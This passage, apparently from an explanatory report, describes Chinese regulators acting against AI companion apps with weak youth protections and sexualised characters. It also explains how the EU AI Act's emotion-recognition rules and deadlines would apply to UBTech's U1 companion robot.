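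Regulators also acted against smaller apps. After reporters showed that users could skip the youth mode on several of them, officials in Hangzhou had the companion app EchoMe withdrawn from app stores for changes. It had not returned by 21 July. Another app added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. On 20 July, *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) reported that the national internet regulator was starting a four-month campaign to protect minors online, with suggestive AI characters among its first targets.

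These cases involve apps and mostly concern sexual content and children. No penalty under the Measures against UBTech or another maker of companion robots seems to have become public. Regulators can find an indecent character by opening an app, but they would need records from inside an owner's home to show that a robot failed to detect the owner's despair. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) quotes Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute as saying that more detailed supervision and supporting standards still have to follow.

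### Selling the U1 in Europe

UBTech plans to seek certification for overseas markets in 2027. In the European Union, the U1 would come under the AI Act, which defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. Software that judges a mood only from what someone writes is not covered by this definition. The Act's introductory text lists happiness and embarrassment as emotions but treats fatigue as a physical state, so at least one of the four states named in reports on the U1 would not count as an emotion.

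Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would not stop someone from using a U1 at home. But a hotel that put one at its reception desk would have to make sure it did not read the emotions of the staff.

Outside those places, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk. An amendment has postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A robot model on sale in Europe by then would generally be exempt until its maker changed the design significantly.

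For later models, the maker must state the system's accuracy, and the metric used, in the instructions for use. A U1 that first went on sale in Europe in 2028 would need instructions that explain what its "90 percent" means.
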